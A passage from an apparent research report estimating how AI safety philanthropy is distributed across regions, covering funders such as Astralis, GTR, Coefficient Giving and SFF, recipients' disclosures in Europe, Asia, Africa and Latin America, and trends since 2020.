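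Only part of Astralis's money goes to its regional priorities. An undated job advertisement, Astralis Foundation's *AI Governance Fund Lead*, lists $5.8 million raised and deployed by its Shared Horizons fund, which concentrates on European and Chinese AI policy, through grants to 11 organisations. Astralis as a whole had by then raised more than $20 million and passed it to 14 organisations, so Shared Horizons accounted for at most 29% of the money.

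The Shared Horizons money may not have gone to teams in China or Europe, since groups elsewhere also work on Chinese and European policy. Some of the money outside the fund may also have gone to European groups.

Another Astralis Foundation job posting lists possible specialisations for grantmakers, including Asia, European policy, field-building and public understanding. The last two aren't tied to any region.

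The list also includes middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals run with Macroscopic, offers about $10 million for work on this subject. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. The money could go to any of the four regions, but it could also go to Canada, Australia or Britain. Much of it may not reach anyone before 2027, because applications closed on 23 October and Astralis allowed up to eight weeks for a final decision.

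### GTR, Macroscopic, Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund

Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa set up the Global Technology Risk Foundation (GTR) in Berlin in 2023. In September 2026, he committed €50 million to its new AI safety fund. Spread over three to seven years, that is about €7 million to €17 million a year.

GTR has no geographic focus, but its known grantees suggest a tilt toward Germany. Manifund names four grantees since 2023. Two, the KIRA Center and Safe AI Germany, are German, and a third, Apollo Research, is generally known as British. The fourth, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is harder to assign to a country. The grant amounts aren't public, and the new fund accepts applications from anywhere, so a smaller share of its future grants may go to Germany. If half the money went to continental Europe, the region would receive roughly €4 million to €8 million a year. GTR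 alone would then probably give Europe more than SFF's 2025 round did.

Macroscopic's AI work focuses on preventing the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems. It also funds work on reason and democracy, and invests in companies. Its grants range from $100,000 to $15 million, so one large grant could greatly change a small region's total. Macroscopic finds most of its grantees itself and doesn't answer most of the proposals it receives, so groups its staff don't already know may find it hard to reach.

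Longview directed more than $75 million in 2025, including more than $60 million for AI safety. Its only published figure for one of its own funds is the 18 organisations that the Frontier AI Fund supported between December 2024 and September 2025. Manifund's profiles of Longview and Macroscopic don't list recipients, so they can't be used to estimate the share of funding that goes to each region.

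The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes fast grants to fill urgent gaps, has made more than 150 grants since September 2023, but Manifund's Trace database has only 49 records for it. The fund's account on Manifund's platform lists 45 grants from January 2025 to October 2026. They total $4.52 million, at most 15% of the money the fund has raised.

One of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's known contributions is to the Alignment Project, a global research programme run by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The project has raised £27 million and selected its first 60 award winners. Companies, other philanthropies and Canadian bodies also contributed. The fund's money goes to a British programme, but the researchers it supports may work in other countries. The size of the fund's contribution isn't public, so it can't be divided among countries.

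### Scenarios for Astralis's early grants

Of these funders, only Astralis has both a published total and a stated preference for Asia and continental Europe. The scenarios below assume that 25%, 50% or 75% of its first $30 million went to those two regions. These percentages are not estimates of how Astralis actually distributed the money.

For comparison, SFF's 2025 round and Coefficient's checkable 2025 grants include about $4.15 million for Asia and continental Europe: $2.01 million to European charities in SFF's round, $0.34 million to the Singapore hub and $1.80 million in probable European grants from Coefficient. Manifund's regrantors added about $6,000, too little to affect the result.

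If Coefficient's European grants came to $7.5 million, as its 45-grant sample suggests, the two regions would have received $9.85 million from SFF and Coefficient. The table compares the scenarios with both figures.

| Scenario: share to Asia and continental Europe | Amount from Astralis | Compared with $4.15m found | Compared with $9.85m estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $7.5m | 1.8 times | 0.8 times |
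| 50% | $15.0m | 3.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 75% | $22.5m | 5.4 times | 2.3 times |

The comparison slightly favours Astralis because its figure covers 18 months, while the others cover about a year. Even in the lowest scenario, though, its grants to the two regions exceed the total found for those regions in the SFF and Coefficient records.

The effect on the combined share is smaller, because SFF and Coefficient together gave $443.6 million in 2025, and Astralis's $30 million raises that total only to $473.6 million.

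| | Share based on grants found | Share with Coefficient's sample scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Without Astralis | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 25% scenario | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 50% scenario | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| 75% scenario | 5.6% | 6.8% |

The 25% scenario has the most support, since the Shared Horizons fund accounted for at most 29% of Astralis's money when it reported $20 million. Even if all of that fund's grants counted as European or Asian, about 30% of Astralis's other money would also have had to go to those regions for the total to reach 50%, and about 65% for it to reach 75%. A 65% share seems unlikely for grants made across the whole field, though a few large European grants would be enough to reach it.

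Astralis could matter more in 2026. The same 25%, 50% and 75% shares of $60 million would be $15 million, $30 million and $45 million, compared with about $5.8 million for the two regions in SFF's 2026 round, counted by legal seat. But "mobilised" money may not have reached recipients yet, and even $45 million would be about 4% of the combined total if Coefficient gives $1 billion that year.

### Whether the missing money could reverse the result

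Even if the less transparent funders had sent all their 2025 money outside the United States and United Kingdom, those two countries would still have received most of the total. Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave about $135 million together, if all of Astralis's early money counts towards that year. If all of that went to other countries and Coefficient's unexamined grants resembled its checkable ones, other countries would have received about 27% of the money from these four funders, SFF and Coefficient. The share would be 31% if Coefficient's hard-to-place grants also went to other countries.

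Only Coefficient could reverse the result in 2026. If its total reaches $1 billion, about $473 million of that will be missing from both the database totals from the start of November and the three missing grants. Some of that money may not have been committed yet. If the listed grants resemble the 2025 sample, nearly all of the $473 million would have to go outside the United States and United Kingdom for other countries to receive half of Coefficient's money. Nothing in Coefficient's announcements suggests this is likely.

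The ranking of the smaller regions is much less certain. In SFF's 2025 round, counted by place of work, Africa received $369,000 and Asia $336,000. The Coefficient grants that could be checked included none for either region. Astralis's grants usually start at about $50,000, and if it gave that much to the Singapore hub in 2025, Asia received more than Africa. A $2 million grant to an African group would reverse the order again, unless Asia also received large grants that aren't public.

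## What organisations in each region report

Recipients' own records include several gifts missing from the funders' lists, but not enough to give a total for any region. The clearest figures for 2025 come from two organisations in continental Europe. The KIRA Center in Berlin received about €175,000 in donations, and the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels spent €7.28 million on work on AI and three other technologies. The only evidence for Asia, Africa and Latin America is isolated grants and public appeals for money.

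Sums and percentages below are own calculations unless a source is named.

Adding recipients' income to the funders' totals would count some money twice, as with regranting. A budget can also include government grants, donations for other causes and savings from earlier years. But a recipient's donor list can reveal a gift that the funder hasn't published.

Public appeals are weaker evidence. They show what a project costs and how much its organisers want, but a project that has raised nothing on one website may have donors elsewhere. The organisers also have a reason to stress how little money they have. Many people who write about funding gaps in their own region do too, because they often need that funding themselves. Their accounts may well be right, but they can't replace a list of grants.

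Groups that close stop publishing reports and may take down their websites, so a survey of existing groups will miss whatever donors gave to the closed ones.

### Germany

KIRA is a think tank that advises politicians on AI. It reports its finances to a public register because it lobbies the German parliament and government. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists donations to KIRA of between €170,001 and €180,000 for 2025, and names each donor who gave more than both €10,000 and a tenth of the total.

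| Donor | Amount | Share of KIRA's donations |
|---|---|---|
| GTR Foundation | €110,001–120,000 | 61–71% |
| Reinhard Wiesemann | €30,001–40,000 | 17–24% |
| Mercator Stiftung | €10,001–20,000 | 10–12% |
| All unnamed donors together | Less than about €22,000 | 0–12% |

GTR doesn't publish the size of its grants, so this gift is missing from the funders' records. Even if GTR spreads its new €50 million fund over seven years, the gift to KIRA would be less than 2% of one year's spending, so it gives little indication of how much of the new fund will stay in Germany.

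The entry also implies that no unnamed donor gave more than €18,000 in 2025, which rules out a typical grant from Coefficient Giving or SFF. KIRA received no public grants above €10,000 and no membership fees, so its budget, unlike most, consists almost entirely of private donations.

KIRA is also unusually easy to place, because all three ways of placing a grant put it in continental Europe. It has a German legal form and a Berlin address, and it lobbies mainly the German government, for example to set up an AI security institute.

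Few German recipients disclose this much. The register covers organisations that lobby, so a research group or a training programme may have no entry. Safe AI Germany also has GTR money, but the amount isn't public. A total for Germany would also include the ELLIS Institute's $1 million from Coefficient, which is several times KIRA's annual income.

### France

SaferAI, which works on risk management for AI companies and regulators, says it has several institutional and private funders in AI safety but can't publish a full list, according to Manifund. SFF's 2025 grant is therefore only part of its income, and outsiders can't tell what share. SaferAI estimated that it could use more than €2 million in additional funding for its plans.

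Adam Gleave, one of SaferAI's known donors, had a budget to give away through Manifund and allocated most of his remaining $125,000 or so to SaferAI. At the time, its director took no salary and lived on other grants. If those grants were made out to him personally, a search for SaferAI's name would miss money that was keeping the organisation running.

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) works in Paris on policy, teaching and public information. It sought between $150,000 and $400,000 for its 2026 campaign for international limits on AI in an appeal titled *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*. A month before the deadline, the appeal had raised nothing.

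CeSIA wanted the $150,000 to cover the first half of 2026 while it finalised funding from institutions, and SFF later recommended a grant to it. In an earlier Manifund appeal, CeSIA said it had already raised $150,000 for the project it described. One would-be donor complained that the appeal had closed too quickly, with a high minimum and little publicity. An appeal can therefore fail as much because of how the platform works as because of what donors think of the group.

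CeSIA's team also created ML4Good, a bootcamp programme that received 61% of the money Coefficient probably gave to continental Europe, according to the 2025 records that could be checked. It is less certain that this money belongs under continental Europe, because both grants are listed in pounds and the programme trains people across the world. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) gives the smaller grant as £114,504, and Good Ventures lists the larger one. CeSIA says the programme trains about 200 people a year.

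ML4Good's organisers may still work mainly in Europe, and a funder can pay a French team in sterling. But if ML4Good doesn't count as continental European, the region's total in those records falls from $1.80 million to about $0.71 million, or 0.17% of Coefficient's 2025 giving. This one training programme received more than all the region's policy and research grants in those records combined.

ML4Good's budget isn't purely philanthropic either. In his *CV*, Segerie (2026) describes the programme, which he founded, as funded by the European Commission, so counting its whole budget as private giving would overstate how much philanthropy reaches Europe.

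A survey of funders may produce a better count. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA have sent public funders, foundations and investors a questionnaire about their spending on AI safety and cybersecurity research. They want to map current funding and find gaps and overlaps, which suggests that people at the centre of French AI policy don't have a complete picture either.

### Brussels and Geneva

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is the largest European organisation in this comparison, but much of its work is unrelated to AI. It runs programmes on advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and interventions in the climate. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its total spending but doesn't break it down by programme.

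If AI accounted for a quarter of CFG's total spending, that would be €1.8 million, roughly as much as SFF recommended for all charities in continental Europe that year. If AI accounted for a quarter of direct project costs only, which are just under half of the total, it would be about €0.9 million. Both figures assume an equal split, which may be wrong.

Some of the AI work would also not count as AI safety under a strict definition. CFG's best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", a large shared European research institution for trustworthy AI. Its supporters hope it would make AI safer, but they also want Europe to compete in building AI. CFG also tracks how the EU enforces its laws on privacy and online platforms.

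Much of the money for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) came from donors who aren't in the table at the start of this report. According to CFG's *Our funding*, the Dreamery Foundation and the Tanka Foundation provided the seed money, which covers basic costs for five years, and the Powoki Foundation gives general support. Dreamery's gifts are part of the philanthropy of CFG co-founder Steven Schuurman. A count that starts from the American and British funders' databases will miss European donors like these.

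CFG's list of donors for particular programmes is less informative. It includes the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which publishes no itemised list of its own, so CFG documents a connection that the fund's accounts don't. It also includes the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Giving What We Can USA, which pass on other people's money, so their names alone don't show who gave the money or which programme it paid for. SFF has an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but so do many donors with no interest in AI.

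CFG gives no amounts for any of these donors. It also receives money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body, for a project on governing attempts to cool the planet. Subtracting that project's budget would bring the total closer to private giving for AI, but the report doesn't list it.

Organisations also don't always spend donations in the year they receive them. CFG's income in 2025 was €5.58 million, and it covered the other €1.70 million of its spending from reserves built up from earlier donations. Almost a quarter of its 2025 spending therefore came from gifts that appear under previous years in donors' records.

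CFG works in Belgium but seems to be legally based in the Netherlands, because its tax disclosure is in the name of a Dutch foundation, Stichting CFG. Both countries are in continental Europe, so the choice between them doesn't affect the regional share, but it would completely change a ranking of countries.

Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* gives a Geneva address for the institute, which supports the earlier decision to count its SFF grant as Swiss. But the institute teaches diplomats about advanced AI and studies international agreements, so its work is aimed at governments everywhere, not Switzerland in particular. In its early years after 2021, it worked on global catastrophic risks more generally, so older grants to it may fall outside AI safety philanthropy.

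### Whether a few European countries take most of the money

The money that can be traced goes to a few countries. SFF's 2025 grants to continental European charities went to five countries, with almost half of the money going to the Czech Republic. The recipients' records add only one more country, Belgium.

The accounts of Epistea, the larger of the two Czech recipients, would not be enough to show how much money supports work in the Czech Republic, because a team can be in a different country from the organisation that receives its grant. SFF's 2026 grants to Simplex and ACS are examples.

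Country rankings are even more sensitive to single organisations than regional shares are. Belgium would have about ten times as much as KIRA received in Germany if a quarter of CFG's spending were counted as AI spending, but nothing in this comparison if CFG were assigned to the Netherlands. Neither result would be strong evidence of how interested donors are in Belgian or Dutch groups in general.

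Language may also affect which countries receive funding. In the wider field of AI and society, the European AI & Society Fund's *Funding landscape review* (2023) found that Germany was much better served than other countries, while grantees in Spain and Poland struggled to gain recognition for work in local languages. AI safety groups in those countries may have the same trouble with funders. They would also be harder for outsiders to find, so the concentration in a few countries is probably real but somewhat weaker than it appears.

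### Asia

The Packard Foundation, an American funder not in the opening table, has funded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of leading scientists on the risks of AI that are best known for bringing Chinese and Western scientists together. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 for the meetings in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

The recipient is generally known as an American organisation, although Packard's entry doesn't give its location. If it is American, both grants count as American by legal seat, and probably by place of work. By region served, they could count partly as Asian, but their stated purpose is to bring together scientists "from around the world", so the full amount can hardly count as Chinese.

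| How to treat Packard's $300,000 for 2025 | Added to Asia | Asia's total with SFF's Singapore grant |
|---|---|---|
| By legal seat or place of work, if American | $0 | $336,000 |
| Half to Asia by region served | $150,000 | $486,000 |
| All to Asia by region served | $300,000 | $636,000 |

The split in the middle row is made up. It seems better to put such grants in a separate international group, because dividing a conference grant among the guests' home countries makes the figures look more precise than they are. In the last row, Asia's total almost doubles even though Asian organisations receive no more money.

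Coefficient has supported the same work. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* reproduces an entry for two Coefficient grants for AI policy work, apparently to the same organisation, totalling $1,167,513. Packard's funding brings the total to $1.62 million, 28% of it from Packard. The dates of Coefficient's grants aren't clear, so they can't be compared with Packard's year by year.

Packard's grants are easy to overlook, even for someone who searches its database, because it filed them under headings that don't mention AI. The 2025 grant is under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant is under a heading for democracy, rights and governance. Other large foundations with broad programmes may have made similar grants, which a search limited to funders known for AI safety would miss.

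#### China

The amount of foreign AI safety money reaching groups inside China is unknown. Concordia AI in Beijing is probably the best-known Chinese AI safety organisation, but it doesn't appear in the SFF rounds or in the Coefficient grants examined earlier. SFF and BlueDot can't send money to China. Astralis is interested in Chinese AI policy, though it could pursue that through groups in other countries. Chinese companies, universities or public bodies may also fund safety research, but that money wouldn't appear in Western philanthropic records.

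#### Singapore

Singapore has the clearest record in Asia because one organisation, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, has named grants from SFF and support from Astralis. The hub's total income is unknown because Astralis doesn't publish how much it gives. Organisations based elsewhere can also work in Singapore. CeSIA, for instance, planned to spend part of its 2026 appeal on a workshop there with safety teams from AI companies. Classified by place of work, that would have been a French grant with some travel costs.

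#### Japan

Little funding for Japan is documented. The largest item is $72,827 from the Long-Term Future Fund for a workshop, which went to a mostly British team. No grant to the AI Alignment Network, a local group in Tokyo, appears in the records examined so far. These records don't establish that Japan's total is close to zero, because a Japanese group could have local donors or university funding, or be among the many individual grantees whose location isn't public.

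#### India

India's total is also unknown, but it may be low because Indian charities need government permission to accept donations from abroad, and BlueDot doesn't send money to the country. CeSIA's appeal included an event at the AI summit in Delhi, so a record that mentioned only Delhi could make a French diplomatic campaign look like support for Indian AI safety.

### Africa

Coefficient has paid for at least one programme for African students, although none of its checkable grants for 2025 names an African group. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it recommended $294,000 to Cecil Abungu for a research fellowship for students and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. Abungu leads the ILINA Program, SFF's only identifiable African grantee, so the fellowship was probably an early version of ILINA.

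The grant's description contains neither "ILINA" nor "Kenya", so a search for either would have missed a sum not much smaller than SFF's 2025 grant to ILINA. The fellowship was about effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Reducing risks from AI is a major concern in both, but a count using a strict definition of AI safety could exclude the whole $294,000.

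ILINA has also asked for donations on Manifund. Its proposal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, would give each junior fellow a $12,000 stipend and pay for travel to conferences. ILINA still had $79,950 to raise, enough for six stipends and some travel. It says the higher stipends would be in line with those of other fellowships on extreme AI risks, and it cites its record of helping Africans enter leading AI governance organisations. Some of those jobs are presumably outside Africa, which would mean that money spent in Africa has trained people who went on to work abroad.

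The sums that other African projects have sought vary widely:

| Project | Amount sought or cost | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town | About $20,500 per fellow | Money for six fellows |
| AI Safety East Africa | $500 minimum, $5,000 goal | $0 a month before the deadline |
| Centre for African AI Risk and Governance | $100,000–250,000 for a pilot project | Applications planned by December 2026 |

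Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* describes a programme in South Africa that already had money for six fellows, or about $123,000 at the stated cost per fellow. The programme works with ILINA, the University of Cape Town and the Global Centre on AI Governance. Adding these partners' budgets together could count the same money twice, since one may receive money that another has already reported.

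The programme is meant to give African researchers a way into AI safety, but it also offers a place in Cape Town to foreigners who would struggle to get visas for the usual American and British centres. Bringing foreigners to Cape Town reverses the pattern of fellowships that fly people to San Francisco. All six fellows would count as African by place of work, though some might not by origin.

According to Manifund, Cape Town also has a new community site from the Foresight Institute, one of the established American programmes. The site doesn't show that any grant money has followed.

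AI Safety East Africa operates with almost no grants. Kyalo reports in *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* that volunteers taught 40 people from six countries in 2025, and 22 finished the course. Kyalo's fundraising appeal sought $5,000, less than half of one ILINA stipend. The programme would add very little to a regional funding total, though it may have introduced more people to the subject than some much larger grants did.

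Funding for the new Centre for African AI Risk and Governance could be counted under different regions depending on the centre's legal structure. Manifund's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance* lists Rwanda, South Africa and Kenya as possible places to register, and an American or British fiscal sponsor as an alternative. A $250,000 grant received through an American sponsor would not count as African by legal seat. If the centre registered in Rwanda, the same grant would count as African under all three counting rules, provided most of the team works on the continent.

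AI Safety Nigeria runs courses on AI governance for researchers and officials. People involved in that work say it receives almost no funding and that about ten people at most work on AI safety in Africa. That number seems too low given the groups described above, unless it includes only full-time workers. Organisers in one country may not know about projects in another, and a foreign funder would know even less.

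One larger grant might also count partly towards Africa. The Centre for AI Security and Access, which received $325,000 from SFF in 2025, works on Africa's role in the safety of the most advanced AI systems. This strengthens the case for counting the grant towards Africa by region served, but it doesn't show where the staff work, so the grant is still hard to classify by place of work.

Africa's total is therefore unknown. SFF's grants to ILINA are well documented, but adding them to Abungu's grant, the six fellowships in Cape Town and a few funding appeals would not give a reliable total. The amounts come from different years and may overlap, and donors have not yet given the money sought in the appeals.

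### Latin America

Buenos Aires has the largest known AI safety community in Latin America, and Coefficient has helped pay for research training there. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has a couple of hundred members and runs courses with BlueDot. Its members have published work on technical problems such as monitoring how AI models reason, often after short research competitions. A related programme, AI Safety Argentina, offers students six months of paid research with a mentor.

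Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina* records a $77,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for the programme of that name at the University of Buenos Aires. It is one of the few grants that count as Latin American both by where the work is done and by the region it serves. Open Philanthropy filed it outside its AI category, as it did with Epistea's conference.

The table combines this grant with the Latin American grants from earlier sections. The grants come from several years, so the total isn't an annual figure.

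| Grant | Amount | Connection to Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Argentina, from Open Philanthropy | $77,000 | Training in Buenos Aires |
| An individual, from the Long-Term Future Fund | $6,000 | Study and research in Buenos Aires |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, policy work, from Open Philanthropy | $110,000 | Serves Latin America and the EU |
| The same group, website on AI risks, from Open Philanthropy | $212,510 | Serves Spanish speakers |
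| The same group, from Manifund's charity | $12,500 | Paid through an American sponsor |
| Total | $418,010 | |

Only the first two grants, $83,000 or 20% of the total, clearly paid for work in Latin America. The Observatorio is Spanish, but it studies risks in Latin America and writes for readers there. Most of its funding probably counts towards continental Europe if grants are classified by where the work is done, but a large part counts towards Latin America if they are classified by the region served.

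The table is certainly incomplete. A rough estimate from within the region puts Coefficient's support for AI safety training and community-building there at about $800,000, in a handful of grants. The three Coefficient grants in the table total $399,510, about half of that. The rest might have gone to groups whose names don't mention a country, or the estimate might be too high.

Even $800,000 would be very little for a region of this size. The oldest current effort dates from 2022, so spread over four years it would be $200,000 a year, or about 0.05% of what Coefficient gave in 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism, EA Funds and Manifund have also supported community programmes, but their grants can't be added to the total without a list of amounts.

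Some of the missing money may have gone to programmes that no longer exist. Condor Camp, founded by Brazilians, and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City were the region's two best-known ways into the field, and both have closed. Their grants belong in a historical total, even though neither programme would appear in a list of current organisations. Dependence on a few foreign donors makes such closures more likely, because a group that loses its main funder has few others to ask.

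Brazil has several newer groups, including AI Safety Brazil and CEGIA, but this report has no budget figures for them. A proposed Brazilian institute for AI safety has no budget or legal mandate yet, so counting it as an organisation would overstate the size of the field.

Larger sums go to AI in Latin America for purposes other than safety. The regional development bank CAF and Amazon's cloud business have backed LatamGPT, a language model trained on text from the region and coordinated from Chile. The project mainly aims to represent local languages and make the region less dependent on foreign models. If every AI project were counted as AI safety, the safety grants in the table would be a small share of the total.

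A group connected to the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese of whether AI models refuse harmful requests. The group found that a model's willingness to refuse can depend heavily on which minority group the request targets. This is safety research in the ordinary sense, but a university or a public science budget could fund it without any AI safety donors. Brazil may therefore do considerably more safety research than its philanthropic funding suggests.

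## How the distribution has changed since 2020

Continental Europe gets far more AI safety money than it did in 2020, but its share of the total hasn't clearly grown since 2022. In the general rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), charities legally based there received nothing in 2020, $0.7 million in 2022 and $1.7 million in 2024. No AI safety team identifiably based in Asia or Africa appears in SFF's list before 2025, and none in Latin America appears in any year.

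Amounts and shares need separate answers because the field itself has grown so much.

The sums, percentages and country placements below are own calculations unless a source is named.

### The field's yearly totals

The table combines the yearly figures available for the largest funders. It has gaps, and the Coefficient Giving column mixes three different measures.

| Year | SFF, all causes | Coefficient Giving | Other large sums |
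|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5.4m | About $50m (trend line) | No figure |
| 2021 | $19.4m | About $59m (trend line) | Almost $20m in cryptocurrency to one American research group |
| 2022 | $18.2m | No figure | About $32m from the FTX Future Fund by August |
| 2023 | $31.2m | About $46m (AI only) | About $4.3m for AI from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2024 | $40.6m | No figure | No figure |
| 2025 | $34.3m | $409m (two funds) | About $122m from the other funders in the opening table |

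The trend-line figures come from *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, which fits a straight line to the yearly totals of 107 grants. The line rises by $9.3 million a year from 2015 to 2021 but explains only 42% of the variation between years, so the real totals for 2020 and 2021 could be quite different from the line's values. Extending the line to 2025 gives $105 million, a third of what Coefficient's AI fund alone gave that year.

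The 2021 row leaves out about $665 million in cryptocurrency that went to the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from AI. If the table included it, every later year would look like a decline from 2021. The institute has since made grants, including $1.5 million through SFF in 2023.

SFF's column has a break in 2024, when the fund added two ways of giving money alongside its main round. Its total rose by 30% between 2023 and 2024 if these are included, but fell by 36% if they are not.

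Coefficient, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund gave roughly $80 million for AI alone in 2023, or $77 million after removing Coefficient's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund. The comparable figure for 2025 is about $355 million, which counts Coefficient's AI fund and the roughly $29 million of SFF's round that *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns to AI.

Much of that growth may have come in 2025. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* calculates that funding for longtermism and existential risk, a category wider than AI safety, fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024. The commenter thinks the 2025 data can't support a conclusion because they depend too much on when funders publish their grants.

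As funding grew, Coefficient's share of the combined total from Coefficient and SFF also rose, from about 60% in 2023 to 92% in 2025, based on the figures in the table. Coefficient seems to send a smaller share of its money to continental Europe than SFF does, so this shift alone would lower the region's share of the combined total.

Suppose SFF sent 6% of its money to continental Europe in both 2023 and 2025, and Coefficient sent 2%. Those rates are plausible for 2025, but Coefficient's rate for 2023 is unknown.

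| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SFF's money for continental Europe | $1.9m | $2.1m |
| Coefficient's money for continental Europe | $0.9m | $8.2m |
| Total for continental Europe | $2.8m | $10.2m |
| Share of the two funders' giving | 3.6% | 2.3% |

Europe's funding would have almost quadrupled while its share fell by more than a third, without either funder changing its preferences. A rising share in SFF's records therefore doesn't show that Europe's share of the whole field rose.

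### SFF's grants to continental Europe

SFF has published its grants, naming the charity that received each one, for every year since 2020, so its list is the best available source for tracking changes over time. The table covers only rounds open to a broad range of applicants, to match the counts for 2025 and 2026. The ranges for place of work follow the same rule as before.

| Year | Total | Continental Europe, legal seat | Share, legal seat | Share, place of work |
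|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5.43m | $0 | 0% | 0–3.6% |
| 2021 | $19.37m | $0.10m | 0.5% | 0.5–1.2% |
| 2022 | $18.22m | $0.68m | 3.7% | 5.8–6.3% |
| 2023 | $31.24m | $2.22m | 7.1% | 2.6–9.2% |
| 2024 | $19.86m | $1.75m | 8.8% | 5.0–8.9% |
| 2025 | $34.33m | $2.01m | 5.9% | 4.7–9.3% |
| 2026 | $63.13m | $4.14m | 6.5% | 5.6–9.4% |

The upper figure for 2020 consists entirely of $197,000 granted to The Future Society, the American nonprofit with many European staff. The only continental European charity in the 2021 rounds was the European Biostasis Foundation, a Swiss organisation that works on preserving people after death. The 2021 figure by legal seat would therefore be zero if it counted only AI safety grants.

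AI safety grants to European charities began in 2022, with $425,000 for the Prague research group ACS, $214,000 for SaferAI in France and $44,000 for the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands. The Simon Institute in Geneva also received $381,000, but through an American charity, so that grant counts as European only if grants are classified by where the work is done.

Continental European charities received three grants in 2022, eight in 2023 and eleven in 2024. The number has since stayed at about that level, with eight in 2025 and twelve in 2026. By 2024 the recipients included groups in Norway, Germany and Switzerland as well as the Czech Republic and France.

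#### Two grants behind the peak

When grants are counted by the country where the recipient is legally based, Europe's share seems to peak in 2023 and 2024. Much of that peak comes from two grants whose recipients later switched to receiving funds through American payees.

In 2023, $835,000 went to a Swiss foundation for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. That was 38% of Europe's money for the year. SFF has since paid SecureDNA's grants to SecureBio, an American charity. If the Swiss foundation had also received SecureDNA's $1.5 million in 2025, Europe's share by legal seat that year would have been 10.2% instead of 5.9%, making 2025 the peak.

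The largest European grant in 2024 was $505,000 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group generally considered American. The grant counted as European because Epistea, the Czech association, received the money on the group's behalf. Without that grant, Europe's share falls from 8.8% to 6.2%. By 2025 the group had its own legal entity, so its next and much larger grant didn't count as European.

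Classifying grants by place of work avoids most of these reversals, but the share for 2023 still ranges from 2.6% to 9.2%. SecureDNA had collaborators in several countries. The PIBBSS fellowship had a Czech payee but no clear base, and a Swedish association received $378,000 for Fønix, a project on shelters against biological threats. The grants to these three recipients, plus those to The Future Society and the Dutch researcher Koen Holtman, account for the whole difference.

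SFF paid AI Safety Support Ltd $269,000 for Holtman's work. AI Safety Support is generally known as an Australian charity, so the grant would count as Australian if classified by the recipient's legal seat.

#### Money missing from the 2023 list

The list understates the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2023 giving by $11 million. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the fund's two rounds that year distributed $42.3 million.

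Most of the gap comes from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme for which Tallinn was the largest funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) included $9.62 million of Lightspeed's grants in the announcement for the second half of the year. Lightspeed paid in two instalments, and the main list generally leaves out the first. For example, the list shows $23,000 for the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience in Israel, although the full grant was $339,900.

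The announcement also includes dozens of small projects with no receiving charity yet. Several, such as AI Safety Aachen, have names that suggest a European base. The largest, at $325,800, is the "Campos Safer AI Project", presumably SaferAI, whose founder is Siméon Campos.

Adding these probable cases and the missing first instalments raises Europe's 2023 total by about $0.7 million, to $2.9 million. Europe's share falls slightly, from the 7.1% in the table to 6.9%, because the overall total also rises.

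#### Who supported the European grants in 2024

Europe's share in 2025 depended on a few enthusiastic evaluators, but support was broader a year earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) divides each grant among the same three tracks and simulated average evaluator.

| Source of the recommendation | Continental Europe, 2024 | Share of Europe's money |
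|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $850,000 | 49% |
| Freedom Track | $452,000 | 26% |
| Simulated average evaluator | $444,000 | 25% |
| Fairness Track | $0 | 0% |

The average evaluator gave European payees 26% of its money in 2024 and nothing in 2025. It supplied all of the $70,000 for Pour Demain, a Swiss policy group, and most of the $95,000 for SaferAI. Europe's share, counted by where the work was done, was still similar in both years, so the level of support seems to have changed less than its source.

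### Asia, Africa and Latin America in SFF's earlier rounds

SFF funded a few projects connected to Africa and Asia before 2025, but they weren't AI safety projects. In 2022 it recommended $10,000 for the MISE Foundation in Ghana and $30,000 for AddisCoder, an American charity that teaches programming to Ethiopian school students. The two grants made up 0.2% of that year's money. In 2021, $115,000 went through the Mercatus Center in Virginia to Emergent Ventures India, which gives grants to talented people in India.

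If SFF's whole budget counts as AI safety funding, Africa's share began in 2022 and Asia's possibly in 2021. Under a stricter definition, both began in 2025, Africa's with the ILINA Program and Asia's with the Singapore hub.

Funding for work about Asia by teams elsewhere grew earlier. The Oxford China Policy Lab received $10,000 from SFF in 2022, $253,000 in 2023, $219,000 in 2024 and $719,000 in 2025. Its 2026 recommendation is $1.6 million.

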